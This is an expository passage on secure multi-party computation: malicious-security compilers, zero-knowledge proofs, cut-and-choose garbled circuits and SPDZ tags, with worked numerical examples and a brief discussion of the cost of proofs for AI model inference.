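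To recover a compromised server, administrators have to reinstall its software from a copy the intruder could not alter and replace its communication keys. Otherwise, the intruder could read the refresh messages or pose as the server. Administrators have to do this on a schedule because they may never notice a careful intruder. To support proactive recovery, Castro and Liskov gave each PBFT replica a secure coprocessor for its private key, read-only memory for the recovery code and a timer that forces a restart.

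If the intruder has destroyed a share, the other servers can help rebuild it without revealing their own. Suppose server 3 has lost its new share, 9. Servers 1 and 2 choose a random line that is 0 at i = 3, such as 4(i − 3), and add its values to their shares, which change from 10 and 4 to 2 and 0. Server 3 extends the line through these new values to i = 3 and gets 9. If it extends the line to i = 0, it gets 4, but it learns nothing about the secret from that value.

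Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers use refreshes of this kind. They split a signing key among several machines, which can sign a payment together without assembling the key. CGGMP, a signing protocol from 2020, includes a way to refresh the shares. The public key stays the same, so customers keep their addresses.

### Honest parties who are curious

All these models divide the parties into those the adversary controls and those that are honest. Canetti and colleagues asked what happens if some of the honest ones only look honest. Suppose a party that is supposed to publish a random number instead picks a random number r and publishes f₀(r) if its secret bit is 0 and f₁(r) if the bit is 1. Each function only rearranges the possible numbers, so the result is still perfectly random and no outside test can detect the change. But the published number commits the party to its bit.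 If the adversary later corrupts the party, a simulator that did not know the bit would need two inputs, one for each function, that give the same output. For suitable functions, nobody can find such a pair efficiently. Canetti and colleagues show that the usual method of proof therefore fails for every non-trivial protocol, even with perfectly private channels.

A curious party can learn a secret while following the protocol. Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky point out in *MPC with Friends and Foes* (2020) that the standard definition of security restricts what the adversary learns but not what honest parties learn about one another. Suppose four parties share the secret 5 by giving each party i the value 5 + 2i, which protects the secret from one malicious party. If party 1 is malicious and sends its share, 7, to party 2, which holds 9, then party 2 can recover the secret. The standard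 definition does not count this as a breach of privacy.

Telling honest parties to ignore and delete unexpected messages may not help, since the adversary can hide the same information in messages that the protocol requires. Some protocols also disclose parties' inputs by design. Alon and colleagues cite a two-round protocol that Yuval Ishai and colleagues published in 2010, in which honest parties who have identified a cheater may reveal their inputs to other honest parties, one of whom could become corrupt later.

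Their stronger definition adds a second simulator. For any t malicious parties and any h other parties, one simulator must reproduce what the malicious parties see, and the other must reproduce what the h curious parties see. The second simulator also gets everything the malicious parties would know in the ideal world, because they could send it to their curious neighbours. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, protocols can meet this definition for every functionality, with guaranteed output for the honest parties, exactly when

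$$2t + h < n$$

If no parties are curious, the requirement is an honest majority, so a group with one malicious party needs at least three members. Adding one curious party raises the minimum to four.

Treating the curious parties as malicious too does not always give the same protection. With ten parties, two of them malicious and five curious, the formula is satisfied because 4 + 5 is less than 10. But no protocol can guarantee output for every functionality against seven malicious parties out of ten. Even when a higher malicious limit is possible, it may not stop the leak. The earlier AND protocol, in which party 1 sends its bit to party 2, is secure against a malicious party 2, yet an honest party 2 that holds 0 still learns the bit.

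Three parties are too few because a malicious party can help a curious one learn the output while keeping it from the third. Suppose A and C each hold a random secret string, and B holds a scrambled version of each that it cannot unscramble. All three are supposed to learn both strings. Any protocol has a round when A or C, say A, could combine what it has with what B has and get a clearly better chance of working out both strings than C and B could together. A stops at that round and later sends B everything it has. B then has a better chance of knowing both strings than C does. In the ideal world, A could keep C from learning both strings only by submitting a false one, but then B would not learn both either.

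The stronger definition can also require an extra round of communication. Alon and colleagues show that with one malicious and one curious party, some functionalities cannot be computed securely in two rounds, but three rounds are enough for any functionality when there are at least nine parties.

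## Making every party prove that it followed the protocol

Semi-honest parties are easier to design for than malicious ones because they always send the messages the protocol prescribes. In 1987 Goldreich and colleagues showed that a designer can start with a protocol for semi-honest parties and use a fixed procedure to convert it into one that withstands malicious parties. Goldreich (1998) wrote out most of the proof in *Secure Multi-Party Computation* and called the procedure a compiler. In a compiled protocol, any party that doesn't behave semi-honestly gets caught, and the run then stops.

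In the oblivious transfer described earlier, the compiler has to prevent the receiver from making both of its numbers with the sender's function f. The receiver should make one with f and sample the other directly, so that it can read only one of the sender's two bits. To transfer one of two 100-bit messages, the parties run this 100 times, and the receiver makes the same choice each time.

Unlike a semi-honest receiver, a malicious one can change its choice halfway, pick "random" numbers that suit it, or ignore the instructions and apply f to both values. The sender cannot detect any of this from the numbers it receives. The receiver could show that it followed the protocol by revealing its choice and its random values, but the sender is not supposed to learn the choice. The receiver therefore needs to prove a statement about its secrets without revealing them.

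### Proving that three colours are enough

A zero-knowledge proof is a conversation between a prover and a verifier. It is complete if a prover who has evidence for a true statement always convinces the verifier. It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with tiny probability. It is zero-knowledge if, however the verifier behaves, an efficient simulator without the evidence can produce a conversation that no efficient program can tell from the real one. The verifier could then have produced such a conversation alone, so it learns only that the statement is true.

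Shortly before they published the compiler, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had found such a proof for a statement about graphs, which are sets of points with lines, called edges, between some of them. The prover claims to know a way of colouring the points with three colours so that every edge has different colours at its two ends. One round goes as follows:

1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, for example turning all red points blue, and sends a separate commitment to the colour of each point.
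2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two ends of that edge.
4. The verifier checks that the openings are valid and show two different colours.

Suppose the graph is a wheel, with a hub, five points on the rim, an edge from the hub to each rim point and an edge between each pair of neighbours on the rim. It has 10 edges and no valid colouring. The hub uses up one colour, and the other two would have to alternate around the rim, which is impossible with five points. A cheating prover can get nine edges right at best, and it cannot change a colour once it has sent the commitments. It therefore survives a round with probability at most 9/10. To bring its chance of surviving k rounds below 2<sup>-40</sup>, the verifier needs

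$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\right)^k < 2^{-40} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k > \frac{40\ln 2}{-\ln 0.9} \approx 263.2$$

or 264 rounds. In a large graph with m edges, a cheat may be visible on only one of them, and the same level of certainty takes about 28m rounds.

If the graph has a valid colouring, the verifier sees two different colours in each round. The prover randomly swaps the colours before every round, so each of the six ordered pairs is equally likely, whatever the colouring. If the prover kept the same colours, the verifier could learn the whole colouring edge by edge. A simulator that doesn't know a colouring can guess which edge the verifier will pick, put two random different colours at its ends and commit to arbitrary colours at the other vertices. If the verifier picks another edge, the simulator rewinds it and tries again. For a graph with 10 edges, this takes about ten attempts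 on average, because the commitments hide the guess from the verifier.

This proof can be used for any NP statement because three-colouring is NP-complete. A statement is in NP if anyone can quickly check the evidence for it, as a completed sudoku shows that the puzzle has a solution. An efficient procedure translates any NP statement into a graph that has a valid colouring exactly when the statement is true. The procedure writes the checking of the evidence as a circuit, then replaces each logic gate with a small piece of graph that has a valid colouring only if the gate's output is correct. It also turns the evidence into a colouring, so a prover who has the evidence can run the proof efficiently. Goldreich and colleagues remark that they used NP-completeness to build protocols, when it had previously served mainly to show that problems were hard.

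### Fixing the inputs and the coins

In the first phase of the compiler, each party commits to its input. Without this commitment, the receiver could ask for the first 50 bits of one message and the last 50 bits of the other. It could still prove truthfully that each of its replies was correct for some choice, because nothing would require it to make the same choice throughout.

A commitment alone is not enough, because a bidder in an auction could copy a rival's commitment and send it as its own, entering the same bid without knowing the amount. Each party therefore also proves that it knows the value inside its commitment. This takes a stronger kind of proof, called a proof of knowledge, in which an extractor that can rewind a successful prover can obtain the evidence from it. In the graph example, the extractor lets the prover send its commitments once, then rewinds it repeatedly and asks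 about a different edge each time, until it has read every colour. A bidder who has only copied a commitment fails the proof because it has no evidence to extract.

The second phase gives each party its random bits. If the receiver could choose its own, it could pick a value w, compute f(w) and claim that this was the number it had sampled directly. Its message would match what the protocol prescribes for those random choices, so it could still prove that it had followed the instructions. But it could invert both numbers and read both bits.

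The parties instead toss coins to choose the receiver's random values, as in the coin toss described earlier, except that the receiver must prove that it knows the bit it has committed to and never opens the commitment. Cryptographers call this tossing a coin into a well, because the coin has landed but only one party can see it. The receiver cannot control the result, which must stay hidden from the sender because it would let the sender see which number the receiver had put through f and so learn the receiver's choice.

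The receiver still knows the coins it used to sample the second number. Goldreich therefore needs a slightly stronger assumption about f, namely that inverting it is infeasible even for someone who has those coins.

### The statement behind each message

In the third phase, the parties run the original protocol, and each message comes with a zero-knowledge proof. Without these proofs, the receiver could simply ignore its committed choice and coins and apply f to two values. Let x be the sending party's input, r its random bits and s the randomness that it used in its commitments. Let c be those commitments, h the messages that the party has received so far and m the message it has just sent. The party proves that

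$$\exists\, x, r, s:\quad \mathrm{Com}(x,r;s)=c \ \wedge\ m=\mathrm{next}(x,r,h)$$

Here Com is the commitment scheme and "next" is the protocol's next-message function, which computes the message a party must send. The statement is that some input and random bits match the commitments and make the protocol produce this message. It is an NP statement because anyone who had x, r and s could check it quickly. The verifier takes c, h and m from its own record of the conversation, so the prover cannot prove a statement about a different conversation instead.

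Suppose the receiver committed to choice 0 and its coins give the values z₀ and z₁. The prescribed message is then the pair (f(z₀), z₁). If the receiver sends (f(z₀), f(z₁)) instead, the statement it must prove is false, because the commitments fit only one input x and one string of coins r, and these give a different message. For the same reason, an ordinary proof is enough at this stage, and the receiver does not have to show again that it knows x and r. It also gets only one attempt at sending a false message, because the first failed proof ends the run.

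A party can prove that it followed the protocol only if the protocol prescribes a correct message for every combination of input, coins and history, since otherwise there would be no statement to prove.

### What the compiled protocol guarantees

Goldreich proves that a malicious party can achieve no more against the compiled protocol than it could against the original one by choosing its input at the start, following the instructions and perhaps quitting early. This is the "augmented" semi-honest behaviour mentioned earlier. The proof takes any malicious party A and builds a party B that takes part in the original protocol, running A inside it:

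1. B extracts A's input from the proof of knowledge and enters the original protocol with that input.
2. When A tosses for its coins, B extracts each bit that A has committed to and picks the reply that makes the result match B's own random bit.
3. A and B now have the same input and coins, so the only message for which A can give a valid proof is the one that B has to send in the original protocol. B passes messages on in both directions.
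4. If A sends anything else, its proof fails, except with a tiny probability, and B quits.

B also has to show commitments and proofs to A in the honest party's name, without knowing that party's secrets. B can commit to arbitrary values, because A cannot tell what values the commitments contain, and can use the zero-knowledge simulator to produce the proofs.

The compiler therefore gives full malicious security only if the original protocol is secure against augmented semi-honest parties. Goldreich shows separately that the protocols he compiles have this property, but a designer who compiles another protocol would have to check that it does too.

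A party can still substitute its input, because it can commit to any input it likes. Goldreich and colleagues handle this by defining a party's input as whatever it has committed to. A party can also quit when it dislikes how the run is going. In the version for an honest majority, the parties also share their inputs and coins at the start so that any majority can reconstruct them. If a party quits, the others reconstruct its input and coins, compute its messages themselves, and finish the run. An honest party whose machine crashed would lose its privacy in the same way.

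### Compilers without proofs about code

The compiler requires parties to prove statements about the inner workings of cryptographic functions. In the oblivious transfer, the receiver must prove that one number is the result of applying f to a committed value, so the graph has to encode both f and the commitment scheme. A circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, has more than 100,000 gates. If each gate became ten edges, the graph would have about a million edges, and reducing the chance of accepting a false proof to 2<sup>-40</sup> would take about 28 million rounds. The prover would have to commit to the colour of every point again in each round.

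Coin tossing also adds a lot of work. In Goldreich's version, each usable coin takes κ + 1 tosses, because the parties also have to generate the randomness for a new commitment to it. With κ = 128, a party that needs 1,000 coins takes part in 129,000 tosses, each with its own proof of knowledge. Goldreich did not try to optimise this. He regarded the general results as showing what was possible in principle and advised against using them in practice.

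In 2007 Yuval Ishai, Eyal Kushilevitz, Rafail Ostrovsky and Amit Sahai showed how to build zero-knowledge proofs from secure computation. The prover splits its evidence into shares for several imaginary parties and simulates a semi-honest protocol in which they jointly check whether the evidence is valid. The prover commits to each party's view, and the verifier picks two views for the prover to open. The verifier checks that both parties followed the protocol and got the answer "valid", and that the messages between them are the same in both views.

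With five imagined parties, the prover can use the perfectly secure protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues, which stays secure against two semi-honest parties, so opening two views reveals nothing about the evidence. If the statement is false, a correct run cannot output "valid", so the prover must falsify something, and at least one of the ten pairs of views will show it. A cheat again survives a round with probability at most 9/10, so 264 rounds are enough. This time the number of rounds does not grow with the length of the statement, although a longer statement makes each round more work.

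This makes the proof more efficient, but a statement about f still needs a circuit for f. *Founding cryptography on oblivious transfer* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2008) avoids such statements by combining two protocols. The outer one is secure against malicious parties as long as enough of its participants are honest. The inner one is secure only against semi-honest parties, but needs no honest majority. Ishai and colleagues note that protocols that assume an honest majority, as the outer one does, are typically far more efficient than those that don't.

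Two firms could use this compiler to compare their bids. They imagine, say, 1,000 servers that run the outer protocol on shares of the bids, and they jointly compute each server's steps with the inner protocol. A firm that cheats in a server's steps has in effect corrupted that server. Each firm also secretly watches 125 servers of its choice. It receives the other firm's inputs and random choices for those servers, reruns the inner protocol and checks that the messages match those the other firm sent.

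If a firm cheats on 200 or more servers, the chance that the other firm is watching none of them is at most 0.8<sup>125</sup>, which is below 2<sup>-40</sup>. If it cheats on fewer, those servers and the 125 it watches add up to at most 324, which the outer protocol can tolerate because the total is below a third of the servers. The outer protocol must be secure against an adaptive adversary, since a firm can decide during the run where to cheat.

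Compilers of this kind are called black-box because they only run the semi-honest protocol and look at its messages, without proving anything about its code. They still need a separate oblivious transfer protocol that is secure against malicious parties. In *The IPS Compiler*, Lindell, Pinkas and Oxman (2011) credit the 2008 design with excellent asymptotic efficiency, meaning that it compares well on large computations. They also study its efficiency at realistic sizes, where the many imagined servers matter more because even a small computation has to include them.

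### The price of a succinct proof

Proofs about code also now take much less computation to check. A SNARK, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is a short message that a verifier can check quickly. In some designs, checking takes the same time however long the computation was. The prover now does almost all the work. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the prover's typical overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more, because each elementary step of the computation requires computationally intensive cryptographic operations.

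Anchuri and colleagues use zkLLM as their measured example. This 2024 system lets a company prove that an answer came from a particular language model. The company proves a statement of the same form as in the 1987 compiler, namely that some set of model weights matches a published commitment and produces this output. The proof took around 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Anchuri and colleagues conclude that full proofs for machine-learning models still appear infeasible, since companies run these models constantly and users expect quick answers. However, they are proposing an alternative that needs less computation, and both figures date from before 2025, so full proofs may need less computation in 2026 than they suggest.

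Whether a factor of 1,000 is too much depends on the computation. If a firm takes a millisecond to compute a message in the bid comparison, proving that it did so correctly would take about a second, which hardly matters for a licence worth 55 million. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that training a model could tolerate slower proofs than running it, because training happens rarely. But at the same overhead and on the same hardware, proving a one-month training run would take more than 80 years.

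Anchuri and colleagues' method reduces the time needed to prove a model's answer from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small random part of the computation. The prover commits to all the model's intermediate values, then opens those along a few random paths from the output back to the input. The method is not zero-knowledge, because it reveals the opened values, and its soundness is weaker than that of a full proof. It is designed to catch a company that swaps in a model that behaves substantially differently. For provers that forge the intermediate values in some other way, the only evidence that the method works is from experiments in which the forgeries they tried failed.

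## Checking a party by opening random instances of its work

A party can also show that it works honestly by preparing many copies of the same piece of work. The other party opens some at random, inspects them and uses the rest. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose. It is best known for protecting garbled circuits against a malicious party. Andrew Yao introduced garbled circuits in 1986 for two semi-honest parties. In *SoK*, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) compare protocols for secure computation and suggest protocols of this type for work that consists mainly of comparisons, such as comparing the two firms' bids.

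### A garbled AND gate

A Boolean circuit computes a function with gates, most of which take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1. Suppose the two firms are considering a joint bid. Each enters 1 if it is willing and 0 if it is not, and they want to learn only whether both are willing. Firm 1 makes the garbled gate and firm 2 evaluates it.

Firm 1 picks six random keys: A₀ and A₁ for the two possible values of its own bit, B₀ and B₁ for firm 2's bit, and C₀ and C₁ for the result. It then encrypts the correct result key under each pair of one A key and one B key.

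| Firm 1's bit | Firm 2's bit | Keys that decrypt the row | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A₀ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 0 | 1 | A₀ and B₁ | C₀ |
| 1 | 0 | A₁ and B₀ | C₀ |
| 1 | 1 | A₁ and B₁ | C₁ |

If firm 1 is willing and firm 2 is not, the evaluation goes like this:

1. Firm 1 shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them, along with a list that identifies C₀ as 0 and C₁ as 1.
2. Firm 1 sends A₁, the key for its own bit. To firm 2 this is just a random string.
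3. Firm 2 obtains B₀ by oblivious transfer, so firm 1 does not find out which key it took.
4. Firm 2 decrypts the only row that A₁ and B₀ fit, finds C₀ and reads the result as 0.

Firm 2 would also have found C₀ if firm 1 had been unwilling, and the shuffling hides which row firm 2 decrypted, so firm 2 learns nothing about firm 1's bit. In a larger circuit, the C keys serve as input keys for the next gate, and only the final output keys come with a list of their meanings. Firm 2 can then evaluate thousands of gates without learning any of the intermediate bits.

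A malicious firm 1 can put the wrong keys in the table. With a single AND gate, this gains it nothing useful. For example, it could put C₁ in the second row so that the result always equals firm 2's bit, but entering 1 would have the same effect. Firm 1 can gain more when the circuit compares bids. It could garble its gates so that the final answer is the last binary digit of firm 2's bid. Firm 2, which bids 55 million, would get the answer 1, take it to mean that firm 1's bid is higher, and report it to firm 1. Firm 1 would then know that firm 2's bid is an odd number of millions, which it could not have learned from one honest comparison. Firm 2 cannot notice, because the encryption that protects firm 1's bid also hides what the gates do.

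### Opening half of the circuits

In 2007 Lindell and Pinkas described cut-and-choose as a folklore solution to this problem whose usual description left out crucial details. They supplied the details and a full proof of security. In outline, the maker and the evaluator proceed as follows:

1. The maker garbles the agreed circuit s times, with new keys each time. It sends all the garbled circuits and commits to their input keys.
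2. The parties toss coins to choose half of the circuits.
3. The maker reveals all the keys for the chosen circuits. The evaluator decrypts every row, compares the result with the agreed circuit, and stops if it finds an error.
4. The evaluator discards the opened circuits and evaluates the others on the parties' real inputs.
5. It accepts the result that most of these circuits give.

Suppose s = 8, so the evaluator opens four circuits and evaluates four. There are 70 ways to choose four circuits out of eight. If b of them are bad, the chance that the evaluator opens none of the bad ones is

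$$\binom{8-b}{4}\Big/\binom{8}{4}$$

| Bad circuits | Chance that all escape inspection | Bad circuits among the four evaluated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35/70 | 1 | Correct |
| 2 | 15/70 | 2 | Tie |
| 3 | 5/70 | 3 | Wrong |
| 4 | 1/70 | 4 | Wrong |

The maker's best choice is three bad circuits, which give it a majority with probability 5/70, or about 7%, assuming that a tie does not help it. Lindell and Pinkas are more cautious in their later security analysis in *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer* (2011). They treat a quarter of the circuits, or two out of eight, as enough to cheat, which makes the probability 15/70. The two counts differ by a factor of three whenever s is a multiple of four, which matters little when the target probability is one in a trillion.

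### Why the evaluator must not object

Suppose three of the evaluated circuits give one answer and the fourth gives another. Correct circuits with the same inputs always agree, so the evaluator knows the maker has cheated. It must still accept the majority answer and not reveal that it detected the cheating.

*Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2015) calls this situation absurd and explains why it arises. Firm 1 could make seven correct circuits and one that gives the correct answer if firm 2's bid is odd but a random output if it is even. The bad circuit escapes inspection half the time. If firm 2 stops whenever the answers disagree, firm 1 can then tell whether the bid is odd or even by seeing whether firm 2 stops. A complaint after the run would reveal the same information. If firm 2 always takes the majority answer, the three remaining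 correct circuits outvote the bad one and firm 1 learns nothing extra.

Firm 2 can safely stop if it finds an error in an opened circuit, because neither the choice of circuits nor the check depends on its bid.

### Consistent inputs and working keys

When a protocol evaluates several circuits, a party could enter a different input in each. Firm 2 might enter bids of 10, 30, 50 and 70 million in the four circuits. It would learn that firm 1's bid of 40 million lies between 30 and 50 million, when it should have learned the result of only one comparison. The maker can also gain from inconsistent inputs, although it sees only the majority answer. In an example from Lindell and Pinkas, each circuit computes a sum of products of the parties' inputs. The maker chooses its inputs so that each circuit returns a different bit of the evaluator's input, and the majority answer then shows whether most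 of those bits are 1.

Holding the evaluator to one input is easy. For each input bit, the evaluator makes a single choice in the oblivious transfer, which gives it the matching keys for all the circuits.

The maker's input is harder to check. In the 2007 protocol, the maker commits to its keys many times and opens a random part of these commitments too. The number of commitments grows with the square of the number of circuits. One implementation with 160 circuits and 128 input bits needed 3,276,800 commitments. It took 18 to 40 minutes to compute AES, a standard encryption algorithm, with one party supplying the secret key and the other the data.

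The 2011 protocol removes these commitments by giving the maker's keys an algebraic structure. For each of its input bits i, the maker picks two secret numbers, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. It also picks a secret number r<sub>j</sub> for each circuit j. The key for value b of bit i in circuit j is then a hash of

$$g^{\,a_i^b\, r_j}$$

where g is a public element of a group in which it is hard to recover exponents. The maker first publishes g raised to each of its secret numbers, which fixes all its keys. To open circuit j, it reveals r<sub>j</sub>, and the evaluator can compute the maker's keys for that circuit. For the circuits to be evaluated, the maker sends only the values that match its real input and proves in zero knowledge that it used the same bit in every circuit. This proof is fairly efficient because it concerns only powers of g, whereas the 1987 compiler needs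 proofs about the code of a whole protocol.

Firm 1 can also cheat when it delivers firm 2's input keys. In a selective-failure attack, it makes all the circuits correctly but puts a useless key into the oblivious transfer, for example in place of the key for a last digit of 0. When firm 2 opens circuits to inspect them, firm 1 shows the correct keys, so firm 2 finds nothing wrong. Firm 2 still notices nothing if its last digit is 1, but if the digit is 0, it cannot evaluate any circuit and has to stop, so firm 1 learns the digit.

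The 2007 protocol prevents this by splitting each of the evaluator's input bits into several random bits, whose sum is even if the original bit is 0 and odd if it is 1. With three parts, a 0 becomes 000, 011, 101 or 110, and a 1 becomes 001, 010, 100 or 111. If firm 1 spoils the 0 key for one part, firm 2 fails half the time whatever its original bit is. Firm 1 learns something only if it spoils a key for every part. If it spoils all three 0 keys, for example, firm 2 can continue only with 111, which it uses a quarter of the time when its bit is 1 and never when its bit is 0. With 40 parts, this difference shrinks to 2<sup>-39</sup>, but a simple version needs 40 times as many oblivious transfers.

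In the 2011 protocol, the evaluator instead secretly chooses which circuits to open before it receives its keys. A modified oblivious transfer gives it both keys for each input bit in those circuits and only one in the others. The maker can no longer supply good keys for inspection and useless ones for evaluation, because all the keys come through the same transfer and the maker does not know which circuits will be opened. If the maker spoils keys in only a few circuits, the majority is still correct, and if it spoils them in many, the evaluator will almost certainly notice.

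### From 680 circuits to 40

In 2007, Lindell and Pinkas proved that the maker's chance of cheating with s circuits was at most 2<sup>-s/17</sup>, so guaranteeing an error of at most 2<sup>-40</sup> took 680 circuits. Their 2011 protocol, with a tighter analysis, needs 128 for the same guarantee. A semi-honest protocol needs one circuit, so security against a malicious maker multiplies the work by roughly 128.

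In the same year, Abhi Shelat and Chih-hao Shen reduced the number of circuits to 125 by opening 60% of them instead of half, the best proportion when the evaluator takes the majority answer. This requires somewhat less communication but slightly more computing, because the evaluator must check all four rows of each gate in an opened circuit but needs only one row to evaluate a gate. Lindell counts 850 encryptions per gate for 125 circuits and 832 for 128.

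The majority rule is the main reason for these high numbers. The maker succeeds if just over half of the evaluated circuits are bad, so many of its circuits can be correct, which makes the bad ones less likely to be opened. Lindell's protocol, first presented in 2013, gives the evaluator a safe way to act on conflicting answers:

1. The maker uses the same two keys for each output bit in all s circuits, one for 0 and one for 1. It publishes a hash of each, so the evaluator can recognise these keys but cannot work them out in advance.
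2. The evaluator secretly decides for each circuit, with probability 1/2, whether to open it. It evaluates the others first. If two of them give different answers, it now holds both keys for some output bit. Correct circuits would give it only one.
3. The parties run a second, small secure computation. The maker enters the same input as before. The evaluator enters the two keys, or random values if it has no such pair. If the keys are right, it receives the maker's input, and otherwise it receives nothing.
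4. The maker opens the circuits that the evaluator chose in step 2, and the evaluator stops if any of them is bad.
5. If the evaluator had conflicting answers, it computes the correct result itself from both inputs. Otherwise it uses the answer it already has.

So if firm 1's circuits give conflicting answers, firm 2 learns that firm 1's bid is 40 million and compares it with its own 55 million. Firm 1 cannot tell whether this has happened, so the attack with the odd and even bids no longer works. The inspection must come after the second computation, because an opened circuit reveals both output keys, which would let a dishonest evaluator falsely claim to have found a conflict.

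One correct circuit among those evaluated is now enough to give the right result. To cheat, the maker needs every evaluated circuit to be bad and every opened circuit to be good. For each circuit, the evaluator makes the choice the maker needs with probability 1/2, so the chance of cheating successfully is 2<sup>-s</sup>. For s = 8 that is 1/256, and an error of 2<sup>-40</sup> takes 40 circuits. If the evaluator always opened exactly half of the circuits, the chance for s = 8 would be 1/70, and an error of 2<sup>-40</sup> would take 44 circuits.

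The second computation still relies on a majority and needs about 3s circuits, but each has only one AND gate for each bit of the maker's input. For an AES circuit with 6,800 gates, Lindell calculates that the new protocol takes 3.7 million encryptions instead of 11 million and sends less than 40% as much data, but needs more public-key operations. He estimates that it is faster when the main circuit has more than 1.5 AND gates for each bit of the maker's input. A comparison of two seven-bit bids can be done with about seven AND gates, which is below the threshold of 10.5, so the two firms might do better with the older protocol.

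### Sharing the inspection among many computations

If two parties expect to compute the same function many times, they can check the circuits for all the runs together. In Lindell and Riva's *Cut-and-Choose Yao-Based Secure Computation in the Online/Offline and Batch Settings* (2014), the evaluator opens a random sample of the circuits and randomly assigns the rest to groups called buckets, one for each run. With the 2013 method, the maker can cheat only if every circuit in some bucket is bad.

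| Number of runs | Share of circuits opened | Circuits per bucket | Circuits made per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50% | about 20 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 90% | 4 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 15% | 6 | 7.06 |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 4 | 4.08 |

All four rows give an error of at most 2<sup>-40</sup>. For 1,024 runs with 15% of the circuits opened, the maker prepares 7,229 circuits, of which 6,144 go into buckets of six. Its best strategy is to make about 39 of the 7,229 bad. Making more bad circuits raises its chance of filling a bucket with them, but also its chance of being caught. The chance that all 39 escape inspection is about 1 in 570, and the chance that six of them then land in the same bucket is about 1 in 22 billion. The maker therefore succeeds with probability about 1 in 13 trillion, well below 2<sup>-40</sup>.

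Mohassel and Rosulek, in *Non-Interactive Secure 2PC in the Offline/Online and Batch Settings* (2017), describe the saving as an order of magnitude for as few as a thousand runs, but 7.06 circuits is a 5.7-fold reduction from Lindell's 40. The parties can also prepare and inspect the circuits before they know their inputs, which leaves only a few evaluations and some smaller steps for later. Opening 90% of the circuits reduces the bucket size from six to four but requires over five times as many circuits in total.

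One large computation can benefit similarly if the evaluator inspects individual gates instead of whole circuits. In LEGO, a protocol that Jesper Nielsen and Claudio Orlandi published in 2009, the maker sends many garbled gates, the evaluator opens some of them, and the parties join the rest into a circuit that tolerates a few bad gates. Lindell and Pinkas estimated that LEGO would take 2.8 million public-key operations for an AES circuit with 33,000 gates and considered it unlikely to be practical. Authenticated garbling, a later method, needs only one garbled circuit.

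### When random inspection works

Cut-and-choose depends on four properties of garbled circuits that many other kinds of work lack.

The instances must be interchangeable. All s circuits compute the same function, so any of them can be opened or used, and the good ones can make up for the bad. If the maker had to supply eight different pieces of work, such as the steps of a plan, it could choose to cheat on just the most important one. Inspecting four at random would miss that piece half the time, and no other piece could replace it.

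While the maker can still change its instances, it must not be able to predict which ones the other party will open. If firm 1 knew the choice in advance, it could make the opened circuits correct and all the others bad, and it would succeed every time. The maker also has to commit to the keys as well as the encrypted rows. Otherwise, Lindell and Pinkas warn, it might construct a circuit that looks correct with one set of keys and computes something else with another.

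The inspecting party must also determine whether an opened instance is correct. With all the keys, the evaluator can do this without judgement by comparing every row with the agreed circuit. If the check instead missed each bad circuit with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the maker's best strategy under Lindell's protocol would be to make every circuit bad. Each would pass with probability 3/4, because the evaluator might not open it or the check might miss the error. With eight circuits, the maker's chance of success would rise from 1/256 to about 1/10, and reducing that chance to 2<sup>-40</sup> would take 97 circuits instead of 40. If the check always missed a certain kind of error, the maker could put that error in every circuit and succeed however many circuits were used.

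Finally, opening an instance must not reveal private information. An unused garbled circuit contains only random keys and a function that both parties already know, so the evaluator can read all of it without learning anything about the maker's bid. But opening the receiver's messages in an oblivious transfer would reveal the receiver's choice. Ishai and colleagues' imagined servers avoid this kind of problem.

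## Tagging data so that tampering shows, and what protection costs today

In cut-and-choose, the parties check spare copies of the work for cheating, then throw those copies away. They can avoid most of these copies by attaching a check to the data they compute on. In 1989, Rabin and Ben-Or attached checking numbers to single shares, but their protocol needs an honest majority. SPDZ, named after its four designers' initials, uses a similar check against an adversary that may control every party but one. Damgård, Pastro and colleagues introduced SPDZ in 2011 in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*.

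### A tag on every shared value

Suppose three parties calculate mod 101. Each holds one share of a secret key α = 37, one of a value x = 5, and one of the tag αx = 185 ≡ 84. The three shares of each number add up to that number, and none of the parties knows α.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum mod 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key α | 50 | 12 | 76 | 37 |
| Value x | 20 | 61 | 25 | 5 |
| Tag αx | 9 | 33 | 42 | 84 |

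If party 3 adds 1 to its share of x, the value becomes 6, which needs the tag 222, or 20 mod 101. To change the tag from 84 to 20, party 3 has to add the key, 37, to its share of the tag. Party 2 could help by revealing its shares, but party 1's share of the key could still be anything from 0 to 100, so every key remains equally likely and the two cheaters guess correctly with probability 1/101. With a 64-bit prime instead of 101, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion.

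Earlier protocols of this kind tagged each party's share separately for every other party, so the number of tags grew with the square of the number of parties. SPDZ tags the value itself, and each party stores one share of that tag regardless of how many parties there are.

Anyone who knows the key α can forge tags, so the parties must not reveal it while they still rely on it. In the original protocol, they open the key only at the end of the run, after committing to their shares of the tags. In a later version, they never open it. Once the parties have announced their shares of x and found 5, each multiplies 5 by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. They get 62, 74 and 66, which add up to 202, or 0 mod 101. If party 3 has changed the value to 6, the same calculation gives 12, 62 and 91, which add up to 64 mod 101. The parties have to commit to these numbers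 before they open them. Otherwise party 3 could wait to see 12 and 62 and then announce 27, which would make the sum 0 mod 101.

To save work, the parties check all the opened values together, using a random combination of them, just before they reveal the output. Until then, they may be computing with false values. A failed check stops the run before anyone sees the output, but it doesn't show who cheated.

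### Adding and multiplying tagged values

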